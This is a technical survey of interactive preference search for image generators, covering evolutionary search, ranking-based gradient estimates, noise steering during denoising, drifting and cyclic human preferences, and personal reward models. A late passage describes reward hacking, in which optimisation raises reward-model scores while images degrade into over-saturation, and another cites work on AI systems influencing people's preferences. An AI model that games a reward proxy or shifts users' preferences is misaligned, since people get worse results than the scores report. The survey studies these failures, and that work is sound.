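Blending makes the images more similar even if the user picks at random. Two unrelated noise vectors are about 90° apart, but two blends of them are only 30° apart on average. If the user picks random parents again, the average falls to 10° in the next generation and about 3° in the one after. The user's choices affect which images the search settles on, but quick convergence isn't evidence that it has found what the user wanted. A comparison with random picks would help show how much the choices contributed.

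### Why a comparison gives a direction

Evolutionary search changes latent codes at random, and the person rejects the bad results. But the person's choices also contain information about which direction in the latent space leads to images they prefer.

Starting from the current code w, the program draws two directions, ξ₁ and ξ₂, whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. It shows the images with codes w + μξ₁ and w + μξ₂, where μ is small. Over such a short distance f is nearly linear:

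f(w + μξ) ≈ f(w) + μ∇f(w)·ξ.

Someone who makes no mistakes therefore picks the first image exactly when ∇f(w)·(ξ₁ − ξ₂) is positive. Let u be the winner's direction minus the loser's. Whichever image wins,

∇f(w)·u = |∇f(w)·(ξ₁ − ξ₂)| ≥ 0,

so a small enough step along u won't make the image worse.

One such step may point mostly sideways. But the answer depends only on the part of u that lies along the gradient, so the sideways parts are as likely to point one way as the other and average to zero. The part along the gradient averages 2/√π, which gives

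E[u] = (2/√π) ∇f(w) / ‖∇f(w)‖.

The average of many steps therefore points in the direction in which f rises fastest, even though nobody has measured f. The length of this average doesn't depend on how steeply f rises, because error-free answers only give the order of the values.

The approximation fails if μ is too large. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, prove that

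E[∇f(w)·u] ≥ ‖∇f(w)‖ − CμL,

where L limits how sharply f curves and C depends on the number of dimensions. Near a peak the slope is small, so μ has to be small too for this to guarantee progress.

But if μ is too small, the person can't tell the images apart and makes mistakes. Under Thurstone's model, how often this happens depends on r = μ‖∇f(w)‖/σ, the ratio of the typical difference in value to the person's noise. Mistakes multiply the average of u by r/√(1 + r²). The table adjusts the earlier estimate of how well fifty answers recover the uphill direction to account for these mistakes.

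| r | Correct answers | Alignment in 16 dimensions | Alignment in 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Even with a quarter of the answers wrong, the direction is only slightly worse. People mostly make mistakes when the two images are about equally good, and in those cases u is nearly perpendicular to the direction of steepest improvement. Making the changes ten times smaller worsens the result far more, because people are then nearly guessing.

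*Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (Wang, Wang and Johanssson, 2025) finds the same trade-off in a method that compares the current code with a copy moved a distance δ in a random direction. The paper's bound on the remaining slope has one term proportional to Lδ and another proportional to the noise divided by δ. With a fixed δ, neither term shrinks as the number of questions grows, though the stated convergence rate omits the first term. Each step also has a fixed length, so the search keeps moving even when it reaches a peak.

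*First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) shows that under the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models, comparisons near a point w determine the gradient of f there up to a fixed positive factor. Estimating this scaled gradient to within ε takes on the order of d²/ε⁴ comparisons, or d²/ε³ if the curvature of f also changes smoothly. Halving the error takes 16 or 8 times as many comparisons, respectively, and doubling the number of dimensions takes four times as many. If the answers contain no errors, finding only the gradient's direction takes about d log(1/ε) comparisons, which is still more than fifty in 512 dimensions.

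The search would be easier if only a few of the numbers in the code mattered. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (2020) is designed for that case. It treats each answer as a one-bit measurement of the gradient, then applies compressed sensing, which recovers a list of mostly zero entries from few measurements. This assumption seems doubtful for a face generator, because a feature such as glasses may depend on many of the 512 numbers at once.

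### Combining the directions by rank

Tang and colleagues' method, ZO-RankSGD, uses rankings of several images instead of single comparisons. It turns a ranking into pairs and averages the winner's direction minus the loser's over all of them. The new code is

w + η × average of (ξ_winner − ξ_loser),

where η sets the length of the step. With four ranked images, this amounts to giving their directions weights of 3, 1, −1 and −3 and dividing the sum by 6, the number of pairs. If the person only picks the best, the weights are 3, −1, −1 and −1, and the divisor is 3.

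For example, suppose the code has two numbers, the gradient at the current code is (0.6, 0.8), and μ = 0.5. The program tries four random directions.

| Image | Direction ξ | Change in f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.2, 0.3) | +0.48 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 1.4) | +0.41 |
| 3 | (0.4, −1.1) | −0.32 |
| 4 | (−1.0, −0.4) | −0.46 |

The next table shows the direction that each kind of answer gives before dividing by the number of pairs. The last column assumes that the person mistakenly prefers image 2 to image 1, which is easy to do because the two images are almost equally good.

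| Answer | Direction | Angle from the gradient | Angle after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 beats image 2 | (1.7, −1.1) | 86° | 94° |
| Best of four | (4.7, 1.0) | 41° | 58° |
| Full ranking | (5.7, 4.6) | 14° | 18° |

The single comparison is almost useless here because the two images differ mainly in a direction the person doesn't care about. With the full ranking and η = 0.5, the step raises f by 0.59, more than any of the four images did.

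Asking the person to rank more of the images can help more than showing more images. In simulations, Tang and colleagues' method did better with full rankings of 10 images than with only the best of 100. If the person picks only the best image, every pair includes that image's direction in latent space. Part of that direction doesn't lead toward images the person prefers, and adding more rejected images can't average that part out.

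Tang and colleagues prove that after T rounds of error-free rankings in a latent space with d dimensions, the smallest slope the search has reached is on the order of √(d/T). Halving the slope therefore takes four times as many rounds, and reaching the same slope with twice as many dimensions takes twice as many. A slope near zero means that no small change would improve the image much, but there may be a much better image elsewhere in the space.

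On two simulated functions of 100 numbers, the method did about as well as a similar method that used the functions' actual values. The results were similar with 10,000 numbers. It also stayed competitive when the experimenters added noise to the values before ranking them, though the proof doesn't cover that case.

### ZO-RankSGD on Stable Diffusion

Tang and colleagues then used the method to improve images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. They started from the best of several random images and searched over the starting noise, using a sampler that adds no further randomness. The person sees six images at a time and answers two kinds of question:

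1. Rank as many of the best images as they like, which gives the program a direction.
2. Pick the best from a set containing the current favourite, the top image from the ranking and several steps of different lengths along the new direction.

If the person picks the current favourite in the second question, the program asks for another ranking and averages the new direction with the old one. The second question therefore sets the step length and guards against a bad direction. This matters because a full step based on a ranking of six makes a random code about 15% longer, which may spoil the picture.

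After 10 to 20 rounds, the images had more realistic hands and eyes, or included a glass of orange juice specified in the prompt. When CLIP similarity to the prompt replaced the person's choices for 50 rounds, some of the final images were worse than the initial ones.

These are selected examples, and the researchers did the ranking themselves. They also didn't compare the results with the best of an equal number of random images (60 to 120). That comparison matters because the search can explore very few directions. Tang and colleagues give the size of the code as 576 numbers, but this is probably a mistake, since Stable Diffusion's usual latent code has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384. In a space that large, even the best combination of 120 random directions typically has an alignment of less than 0.1 with the gradient. Much of the improvement may therefore come from picking good variants.

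### Choosing noise during denoising

DEMON, which appeared earlier as a competitor to MultiBO, applies the person's choices while the image is still forming. Yeh, Lee and Chen (2024), in *Training-free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, designed it for samplers that add noise at each step. Each denoising step works as follows:

1. Draw K random noises and use each one to produce a candidate for the next, slightly cleaner array.
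2. Finish denoising each candidate without adding more noise, to predict the picture it would lead to.
3. Score the predicted pictures.
4. Combine the K noises, with weights based on the scores, and rescale the result to the usual length of random noise.
5. Use the combined noise for the actual step.

The version that worked best gives noise k the weight

b_k = tanh((R_k − R̄) / τ),

where R_k is the score of its picture, R̄ is the average score and τ controls how quickly the weights level off. Noises with above-average scores get positive weights. The others get negative weights, so the program moves away from them. The other version uses softmax weights, which are always positive and concentrate on the highest-scoring noise when τ is small.

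When a person does the scoring, they pick the one they prefer from 16 predicted pictures. That picture scores +1 and the others −1, so the average is −0.875. With τ equal to the standard deviation of the scores, as Yeh and colleagues recommend, the chosen noise gets a weight of about 1 and each of the others gets about −0.25. After the same choice, ZO-RankSGD would weight the chosen noise and each of the others in the ratio 15 to −1. DEMON would use the same ratio if it didn't apply the tanh. The tanh limits the large positive weight but barely changes the small negative ones.

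Yeh and colleagues prove that the tanh weights improve the expected score if the predicted picture's score matches the average score of the pictures the sampler could still produce. This assumption is most accurate when the sampler adds little noise, and less reliable in the early steps, when the picture can still change a lot.

The test with human choices was very small. One of the researchers steered the model towards a reference photo of a cat, which raised the similarity between the image's features and those of the photo from 0.594 to 0.708. Ordinary sampling without added noise already reached 0.622.

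Yeh and colleagues also had language models judge the pictures. Because the models were more accurate with pairs than with large sets, the program sorted the 16 pictures into a better and a worse half using up to about 32 pairwise comparisons. A person who could only compare pairs would have to do the same at every step, making more than 500 comparisons over 16 steps.

### How these searches compare with fitted models

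A fitted preference model uses every answer, so the third answer can still affect the fortieth question. The methods in this section discard most of that information. Interactive evolution keeps only the selected codes, so it can later create a face much like one the person has already rejected. ZO-RankSGD discards its search direction whenever it moves to a new code. In DEMON, earlier answers affect later steps only through the changes they made to the unfinished picture.

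In return, these methods can work directly with very large codes, whereas Rajagopalan and colleagues consider it impractical to fit their model to a latent space of about 16,000 numbers. But reducing the computation doesn't make the person's answers more informative. At Tang and colleagues' rate, a search over 512 numbers needs 32 times as many rounds as one over 16, so searching a small subspace helps here too.

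Mistakes affect each method differently. A fitted model's estimates can change with later answers. With ZO-RankSGD, the person can give another ranking if a step in the wrong direction makes the image worse. Interactive evolution can recover as long as a good code remains among those selected. DEMON can't undo a denoising step without restarting from that point, so an early mistake about the layout may stay in the picture.

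The table shows how much each method asked of the person. For DEMON, it assumes one choice at each of 16 denoising steps.

| Source | Images per question | Questions | Images in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bontrager and colleagues | 20 | 10 or more | 200 or more |
| Kumada and colleagues | 10 | 6 to 7 | 60 to 70 |
| Tang and colleagues | 6 | 10 to 20 | 60 to 120 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 16 | up to 16 | up to 256 |
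| Rajagopalan and colleagues (fitted model) | 4 | 50 | 200 |

Searches without a preference model seem to need far fewer questions, but their questions contain more images. The totals also don't show which method is best, because the targets and generators differed. The only direct comparison using a person's choices is between MultiBO and DEMON, which search different spaces. In that comparison, DEMON stalled after about 30 rounds.

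Tang and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in future work. When someone selects three of 20 faces, they rank each of the three above each of the other 17, which gives 51 comparisons (though not independent ones). An avatar program could run a few generations of evolution to find a promising kind of face, then fit a model to those comparisons in a small subspace around it.

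## When a person's answers do not fit one fixed preference function

Fitting a model to fifty answers makes sense only if they all reflect the same function f. The choice models described so far also assume that an answer depends only on the difference in value between the images, and that the person can always pick a winner. People sometimes violate each of these assumptions, and a program that treats every such case as random error can draw the wrong conclusion.

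### Preferences that change during the search

Comments from the user study by Nakashima and colleagues show how a search can change what people want. One participant said an image completely unlike the earlier ones inspired them to change their preferences. Another wanted male avatars, wavered a little when female ones appeared, then went back to wanting male ones.

Choosing a face can change how much someone likes it. Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, had 20 people rate 240 computer-generated faces. The participants then chose blindly between pairs of faces that had supposedly flashed up too briefly to see, and the program showed them two faces they had rated equally, with one marked as their choice. They later rated the "chosen" faces higher than before, while their ratings of the others didn't change. The effect remained when the experimenters told people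 that the choices had been random, but it didn't appear when people had to pick the face they liked less. A search that keeps the favourite on the screen might therefore make the person like it a little more each time they choose it.

Larger studies suggest that the overall order is fairly stable. In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* (Kattner and Gast, 2022), people rated 20 paintings or 20 faces from −10 to 10, before and after comparing all 190 pairs. The average rating rose from −0.3 to 0.6 for paintings and from −0.4 to 1.5 for faces. An equal rise for every image wouldn't affect the comparisons. The images' average ratings before and after correlated at 0.92 for paintings and 0.97 for faces. But averages over many people can hide individual changes of mind, and these participants saw a fixed set of images rather than unexpected ones produced by a search.

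### Giving old answers less weight

The simplest repair is a sliding window, which drops all but the most recent data. *Data Driven Drift Correction For Complex Optical Systems* (2025) uses one to keep optical equipment tuned as it drifts. A gentler method multiplies each answer's term in the fit by λ raised to the answer's age:

S(**f**) = −Σ λ^(ageᵢ) ln Φ(zᵢ) + ½ **f**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**f**,

where λ is slightly below 1 and the newest answer has age 0. The table shows how much of a fifty-question session is left.

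| λ | Questions until an answer's weight halves | Total weight of 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 50 |
| 0.98 | 34 | 32 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 18 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 10 |

If the person's preferences didn't change after all, choosing λ = 0.95 throws away almost two-thirds of the evidence.

Nakashima and colleagues propose a similar discount for the rewards in their bandit. They also write that the existing bandit adapts to changing preferences, but it can do so only slowly, because the first reward counts as much as the latest in its win rates. Discounting the rewards would help the program choose which component to vary, but the model that picks the component's new value would still need its own discount.

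The other approach adds time to the kernel:

k((w, t), (w′, t′)) = k(w, w′) × ρ^|t − t′|,

so the same image can have a different value later, and ρ sets how quickly the two values drift apart. In the earlier worked example, one answer gave an estimated gap of 0.434 between two images and reduced the variance of that gap from 1 to 0.780. Once enough time has passed for the correlation to fall to 0.5, the estimate drops to 0.217 and the variance goes back up to 0.945. The growing uncertainty gives the program a reason to show old images again, which discounting the bandit's rewards alone doesn't do.

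Researchers have used related models for other problems. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) lets the values in the Bradley-Terry model change over time, to train language models on preferences expressed at different dates. It assumes only that the total change is limited, so it allows sudden shifts. *Time-Aware Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) simulates a search for molecules in which the importance of several properties drifts smoothly. Preferences might drift similarly in an avatar search if someone cares mostly about age at first and about expression later.

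Both of these repairs need an estimate of how quickly the person's preferences change, and fifty answers are hardly enough to provide one. Repeating some early questions is a weak test. Someone who answers correctly 75% of the time will contradict their own earlier answer 37.5% of the time even if their preferences stay the same, and a completely new preference would only raise that to about 50%. Adding an "I've changed my mind" button, and discounting the earlier answers only when the person presses it, would take fewer questions.

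### Whether such a search finds its maximum

Suppose a person initially values face A at 1.0 and face B at 0.8. The program shows B often, the person grows fond of it, and its value rises to 1.1. B is now the person's favorite, although they originally preferred A. A program that had shown A more often might have ended with A and left the person just as satisfied. Each program would have found the maximum of a function that it helped to create, so w* depends on the search.

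A person can be surprised by what they like without g having changed. The function g gives a value to every image, including ones the person has never imagined, so someone who discovers that they like an unexpected face may have had the same g all along. In that case, the search did what it should. Nakashima and colleagues' participants were satisfied with avatars that differed from their first idea, which could have happened whether or not g changed.

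Asking people about their choices afterwards doesn't settle what they prefer. In an experiment described in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, researchers secretly swapped two faces after a choice, and some people then explained why they had picked the face they had actually rejected. Waiting may not help either. Nakamura and Kawabata cite studies in which changes in preference caused by choosing lasted for a week or even for more than two years.

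*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines the same problem for AI systems in general. It compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for when it can influence people's preferences. Each definition either tends to allow influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious. A person's comparisons don't determine which of their preferences should define success. For an avatar, the final preference is probably the sensible one to use, since the person has to live with the picture afterwards and a changed taste in faces does little harm.

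### When neither image looks better

As a search approaches the best image, the candidates become more alike and the person's choices become nearly random. One participant in Nakashima and colleagues' study wanted to be able to reject both images, because having to pick one had led them down "a completely different path".

Erarslan and colleagues add a third answer, "no preference", by extending Thurstone's model. The person names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than a threshold γ, the just-noticeable difference. With Δ = f(v) − f(u), the probabilities are

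P(v beats u) = Φ((Δ − γ) / (√2 σ)),

P(u beats v) = Φ((−Δ − γ) / (√2 σ)),

P(no preference) = 1 − P(v beats u) − P(u beats v).

Setting γ to 0 gives the original model. The table uses σ = 0.3 and γ = 0.5. Its last column assumes that a person who has to choose goes with whatever slight difference they perceive.

| True gap Δ | v wins | No preference | u wins | v wins if the person must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
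| 0 | 12% | 76% | 12% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 88% |
| 1.0 | 88% | 12% | under 0.1% | 99% |

"No preference" is a useful answer because it indicates that the gap in how much the person likes the two images is small. The next table compares three ways to handle someone who sees no difference, assuming the gap has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the person answers.

| What the program does | Estimated gap | Std. dev. of gap |
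|---|---|---|
| Records "no preference" | 0 | 0.46 |
| Discards the answer | 0 | 1.00 |
| Makes the person choose, and they click v | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Making the person choose turns a random click into evidence that v is much better. Discarding the answer avoids this error but wastes the question, and the same pair may well come up again. Discarding answers also distorts the remaining data. At a true gap of 0.5, the better image wins 98% of the comparisons that have a winner. A model without a threshold, fitted to that rate, would give a gap of about 0.9. Ou and colleagues discarded these answers, along with every "I don't know", because their optimiser could not represent them and replacing them with random preferences would have added noise.

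### Using the threshold to choose questions

Consecutive preferential Bayesian optimisation, a method from Erarslan and colleagues, learns γ from the person's answers and uses it to choose the next candidate. Comparing very close or very unequal candidates gives little information, so the method favours candidates that probably differ from the previous one by about γ.

The table shows how far the final recommendation after 30 rounds fell short of the best value on four of the seven test functions. In every method, the simulated person compared each new candidate with the previous one. The second column gives the share of random pairs in which the simulated person saw no difference.

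| Function | No preference | EUBO | New method, γ fixed at 0 | New method, γ learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 21% | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Six-hump | 34% | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Bohachevsky | 11% | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Ackley | 21% | 0.149 | 0.163 | 0.093 |

Learning the threshold γ gave the best average result on all seven functions, and the advantage was statistically significant on six. Fixing γ at 0 removed most or all of the advantage over EUBO, so the gain came mainly from modelling indifference. Over a broad range of thresholds, the method even did better than when the simulated person always had a preference. But the simulated person followed exactly the model the method assumes.

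In the meat-substitute trial, all three operators were satisfied with the final settings after 30 rounds. Each then made one to four attempts to find settings they preferred, and none succeeded. The trial did not compare the method with any other, and each operator said "no preference" only two to four times, which is very little data for estimating γ.

A threshold also creates a risk for a search that compares each image with the previous one. Benavoli points out that being unable to tell images apart is not transitive. Suppose three faces have values of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, and the person notices only differences above 0.5. They see no difference between the first and second faces, or between the second and third, but they prefer the first to the third. A series of unnoticeable steps can therefore lead to a noticeably worse face. An occasional comparison with an earlier favourite would reveal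 the decline.

### Why cycles happen

People may also say "no preference" because each image is better in a different way. If they have to choose between such images, their answers can form a cycle, in which they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single function can fit these answers, since it would need f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A).

A person can choose carefully and still produce a cycle, preferring face A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen when they score three faces on three features and always pick the face in each pair that is better on at least two of them.

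| Face | Kind expression | Right age | Suitable glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on expression and age, B beats C on expression and glasses, and C beats A on age and glasses. The person would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time.

Kattner and Gast counted how often cycles occur. Twenty images form 1,140 groups of three, and random answers would make a quarter of them, or 285, cyclic. Participants averaged 39 cycles (3% of all groups) with paintings and 53 (5%) with faces.

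Ordinary mistakes could explain that many cycles, so the counts don't show that anyone's preferences were truly cyclic. If someone has a fixed order but gives each answer wrongly with probability p, a group of three becomes a cycle with probability p(1 − p). An error rate of about 4% for paintings and 5% for faces would be enough. Real mistakes are more common between images of similar value, where they are less likely to create cycles, so the true error rates could be higher.

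Reviews disagree about how common violations of transitivity are. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes them as relatively scarce, while *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, González and Sejdinovic, 2020) concludes that inconsistent preferences are ubiquitous in real preference data. But the four real datasets in the second paper cover fights between chameleons, contests between lizards, American football games and citations between research papers. None of them contains one person's choices between pictures, so the first paper is the better guide for an avatar search.

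### A cycle under a one-value model

The table shows the most probable values of three unrelated images after each answer, calculated using Chu and Ghahramani's method. Each image has a prior variance of 1, and σ = 1.

| Latest answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | +0.36 | −0.36 | 0 |
| B beats C | +0.43 | 0 | −0.43 |
| C beats A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After two answers, the model gives A a 68% chance of beating C. The third answer contradicts this prediction. It makes all three values equal, whatever the kernel and noise level, because each image now has one win and one loss, and the win raises its value exactly as much as the loss lowers it.

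The answers still change the model. The standard deviation of the gap between any two images has fallen from 1.41 to 1.01, so the model now gives more probability to the images being about equally good. Three answers of "no preference" would also give three equal estimates, so the program can't distinguish a person who strongly prefers one face in every pair from one who barely sees a difference. If it also fits the noise level, it may treat the person as unreliable and give less weight to their other answers.

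Repeating the three questions would help distinguish the two cases. Someone who is guessing has a one-in-eight chance of giving the same three answers again, while someone with a real cycle would probably repeat them. The one-value model would keep the three estimates equal however often the person repeated those answers, and only the uncertainty of the estimates would shrink.

### When the choice depends on other images

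The features that matter can also vary with the images on show. Kattner and Gast found that the Bradley-Terry-Luce model fitted the pooled choices between paintings but not those between faces. The choices between faces did fit a model that added the gender of the face as a separate feature. This model, called elimination by aspects, ignores whatever two images have in common:

P(v beats u) = (weight of features only v has) / (weight of features only one of them has).

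It lets the importance of a feature depend on the comparison, but it can't represent a stable cycle. The original model also fitted when Kattner and Gast analysed male and female participants separately, so part of the problem may have come from pooling people with different tastes. That pooling doesn't occur when only one person answers.

A person's answers can also depend on the images they saw earlier. In the experiments in *Love at second sight*, the previous face influenced people's judgement of the next one about half as much when one face was upright and the other upside down. This suggests that people partly saw the new face differently and partly repeated their last answer. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* cites a study in which judges' scores for gymnasts moved towards the previous score when the judges thought both gymnasts had the same nationality, and away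 from it when they thought the nationalities differed.

If such effects simply favour the newer image, the program can add a constant b to the gap:

P(v beats u) = Φ((f(v) − f(u) + b) / (√2 σ)),

where v is the newer image. Showing the images side by side in random positions removes any bias towards the left or right. An interface that shows one face at a time can't randomise the order in this way, because the new face always comes second. Erarslan and colleagues say that their model leaves out these effects.

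### Models that allow cycles

Chau and colleagues model every pair directly, as González and colleagues do, but they use the kernel mentioned earlier that allows cycles:

k((a, b), (c, d)) = k(a, c)k(b, d) − k(a, d)k(b, c).

For the three unrelated images, the kernel value between any two pairs is 0, so the model learns each answer separately. After the cycle, it predicts about a 61% chance that the person will repeat each answer, while the one-value model predicts 50%.

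On the chameleon data, this model predicted 78% of new results correctly, compared with 51% for the one-value model. On the lizard data, which had the fewest signs of inconsistency, the figures were 83% and 80%, and the difference was not significant. The one-value model did better in simulations with a single underlying function and few comparisons.

That last case is the closest to an avatar search. If A has beaten B, a one-value model also predicts that A will beat an unrelated face D, because the win raised A's value. In the more general model, the win gives no information about A and D. A program with only fifty answers needs every such inference, so the general model would be worth using only if it were right about cycles quite often.

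Benavoli also advises against using it by default, and recommends modelling the reasons for the inconsistency, such as noise, a threshold or several conflicting criteria. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) models conflicting criteria by replacing f with several functions, perhaps one for expression and another for age. One option counts as better than another only if it is better on all of them.

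### What "best image" means in a cycle

Suppose a person prefers image A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90% of the time, and prefers all three to every other image. There is no Condorcet winner, since each of the three loses to another. The soft Copeland score still ranks images by their average chance of winning, but the ranking depends on which opponents are included. Averaged over the other two, A, B and C each score 50%. If the program adds a near-copy of B, A's score rises to 63% and C's falls to 37%, although the person's preferences haven't changed. In a latent space, A could rank first just because the generator has more codes for faces like B than for faces like C.

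With several functions, the best images are the ones that no other image beats on every criterion. All three faces in the feature table qualify, so the answer is a set instead of a single w*. An avatar program could show the whole set and let the person choose which face to keep. That choice would determine which avatar they get, but it wouldn't show that this face has the highest value of f.

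## Using other people's preferences to save questions

So far, the program has learned about a person's taste only from that person's answers. But people's tastes overlap: hardly anyone wants a face with a distorted eye, for example. A program that has already learned this from other people doesn't need to use any of its fifty questions to find it out.

At one extreme, a reward model replaces the person and the search asks no questions. A program can also start from what earlier users liked, then use the new person's answers to correct that starting point.

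### Searching with a reward model alone

Developers typically use the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula to train a reward model to score the images people chose higher than the ones they rejected. *ImageReward* (2023) used 137,000 expert comparisons. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) used about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators.

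Unlike a person, a reward model r has a gradient. Putting r in place of g completes the chain rule from the start of the report,

∇r(s(w)) with respect to w = J(w)ᵀ ∇r,

so a program can improve the latent code by following the slope uphill. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, do this with the starting noise of a diffusion model:

1. Draw random noise w and generate its picture s(w).
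2. Score the picture with ImageReward, two similar models called PickScore and HPSv2, and CLIP similarity to the prompt. Add up the four scores with fixed weights.
3. Calculate how the total changes with each number in w, and take a small step uphill.
4. Repeat for 50 steps and keep the highest-scoring picture.

Each step also includes a term that keeps the noise at its usual length:

K(w) = (d − 1) ln‖w‖ − ½‖w‖².

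K is highest when the length of w is √(d − 1), which is about 128 for a code of 16,384 numbers. If w becomes 10% too long, the gradient of K is about −0.17w, so a step along it shortens w. But K depends only on length, so it doesn't penalize noise that has the right length but an unnatural pattern.

Eyring and colleagues use generators that turn noise into a picture in a single denoising step. Passing a gradient back through dozens of steps is slow and often unstable. Earlier methods that did so took 10 to 40 minutes per image, while theirs takes 20 to 50 seconds.

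With the generator SD-Turbo, people preferred the optimised images to the unoptimised ones 77% of the time. The share of prompts in which objects had the right colours rose from 55% to 78%. Optimising CLIP similarity alone, rather than several reward models together, improved the colours less and lowered an automatic rating of how attractive the images looked.

### Images that a reward model overrates

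Eyring and colleagues stop after 50 steps partly to avoid the highest-scoring picture, which might score highly because of the reward models' mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines as scores going up while people judge the images to be worse.

Some overrating is unavoidable whenever a program picks the top-scoring image. Suppose people's average liking varies across random images with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest score among 1,000 images will be about 3.6, but people's average liking for that image will be only about 2.9, and the difference is error.

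An image at 2.9 is still very good. Gradient ascent can do more damage because it isn't limited to ordinary images. It follows any direction that raises the score, including directions that increase only the error, and it can end up far from anything in the reward model's training data.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that when a generator was trained to maximise the HPSv2 score, the score kept rising, but image quality collapsed after about 160 steps and the colours became severely over-saturated. Combining reward models helps only if they make different mistakes, but *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that widely used ones all fail to penalise structural flaws in the picture.

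Newer reward models may be harder to exploit. *HPSv3* (2025) reports less reward hacking with its model than with three older ones. These experiments changed the generator's weights, which gives a program more freedom than changing the starting noise. But the poor DNO images described earlier came from optimising noise.

### Average taste and one person's taste

Even a perfect model of average taste would miss whatever is particular to this person. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) measured how much that matters. They generated 5,077 artistic and photographic images with Flux 2 and Nano Banana, and about 200 people rated them on a slider from "bad" to "excellent". Each image got 15 ratings, for about 70,000 in total. They named both the dataset and the model they built from it PAMELA.

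They tested how well several reward models predicted the ratings of 27 people whose data they had kept out of training. HPSv3's scores correlated with a person's ratings at 0.44 on average, and it correctly predicted which of two images the person had rated higher 64% of the time. ImageReward was correct 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A correlation of 0.44 saves surprisingly few questions on its own. If scores and liking are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 1,000 random images will be about 1.4 standard deviations better than average for this person. They could expect the same by picking their favourite of eight random images, which takes seven comparisons.

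Using both is much better. If the program shows the eight highest-scoring images out of 1,000 and the person picks the best, the result is about as good as their favourite of 100 random images. Seven error-free comparisons then do the work of 99. (This is a rough estimate. Noise in the ratings makes the true correlation higher than 0.44, but the images also covered many subjects, and a reward model may be worse at separating faces made from a single prompt.)

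### A reward model for each person

The PAMELA model predicts one person's rating of one image. Two large, frozen pretrained networks convert the image, the prompt, a description of the image's style and content, and details such as the person's age into vectors. The model also learns a separate vector for each person in the training data, to capture tastes that those details don't explain. A small transformer combines these vectors into a predicted rating. Maerten and colleagues trained the model on their own data and on two older sets of ratings of artworks and photographs.

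A new person has no learned vector, so the program has to build one:

1. The person rates 15 images.
2. The program averages the vectors of those images, giving more weight to the ones with higher ratings.
3. It finds the five people in the training data with the most similar averages and blends their learned vectors, with the closest matches counting most.

For the 27 new people, PAMELA predicted the higher-rated image 66.3% of the time, only 2 percentage points more often than HPSv3, which had used none of their ratings. The next table shows how the result depends on the number of images the person rates first.

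| Images rated first | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (HPSv3) | 64.3% |
| 5 | 63.7% |
| 10 | 63.8% |
| 15 | 66.3% |
| 20 | 65.1% |
| 25 | 65.1% |

With five or ten ratings, the personal model was slightly worse than the generic one. The main result is also probably a little high, because 15 is the number that worked best on the same test data.

Another of the paper's tests suggests that borrowing the vectors of five users who seemed similar to a new person added more noise than information. Averaged over all three datasets, leaving out the personal vectors improved predictions for new people from 70.6% to 71.9%, although it worsened predictions for people in the training data.

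The pairs on which people disagree are the most relevant, because a generic model makes the same prediction for everyone. PAMELA predicted 61% of these choices correctly for people in the training data and 55% for new people. That is better than guessing, but a program would still need to ask a new person about most of these pairs.

Other personal reward models take the person's past choices as input instead of learning a vector for each person. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) has a model write likely reasons for a few of the user's choices, then judge new images using those reasons. *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models* (Mo, Ba and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model the images a user liked and disliked, along with learned vectors that all users share. In one example, a new user activated much the same shared vectors as a training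 user who also liked dramatic skies and silhouettes.

### Do people prefer the optimised images?

Maerten and colleagues then used PAMELA to steer a generator by searching over prompts rather than latent codes. In each of up to five rounds, a language model wrote 20 variations of the prompt, the generator produced images from them, and the program kept the variation with the highest predicted rating.

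Six people made 7,650 comparisons of the results for 18 prompts, without knowing how the program had produced each image. The scores in the table are on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. The last column converts them into the chance of being preferred to the image from the original prompt.

| How the program chose the image | Score | Chance of beating the original |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA, for the person judging | 1065 | 57% |
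| PAMELA, for another participant | 1038 | 53% |
| No optimisation | 1016 | – |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align, another generic model | 922 | 37% |

Optimising images for HPSv3 or Q-Align made them worse. Maerten and colleagues describe the results as over-saturated, with a generic "AI look". Saturation may be a matter of taste, since images that PAMELA optimised for younger users were also more saturated. A generic model could have learned a preference for saturation from whichever group supplied most of its training data.

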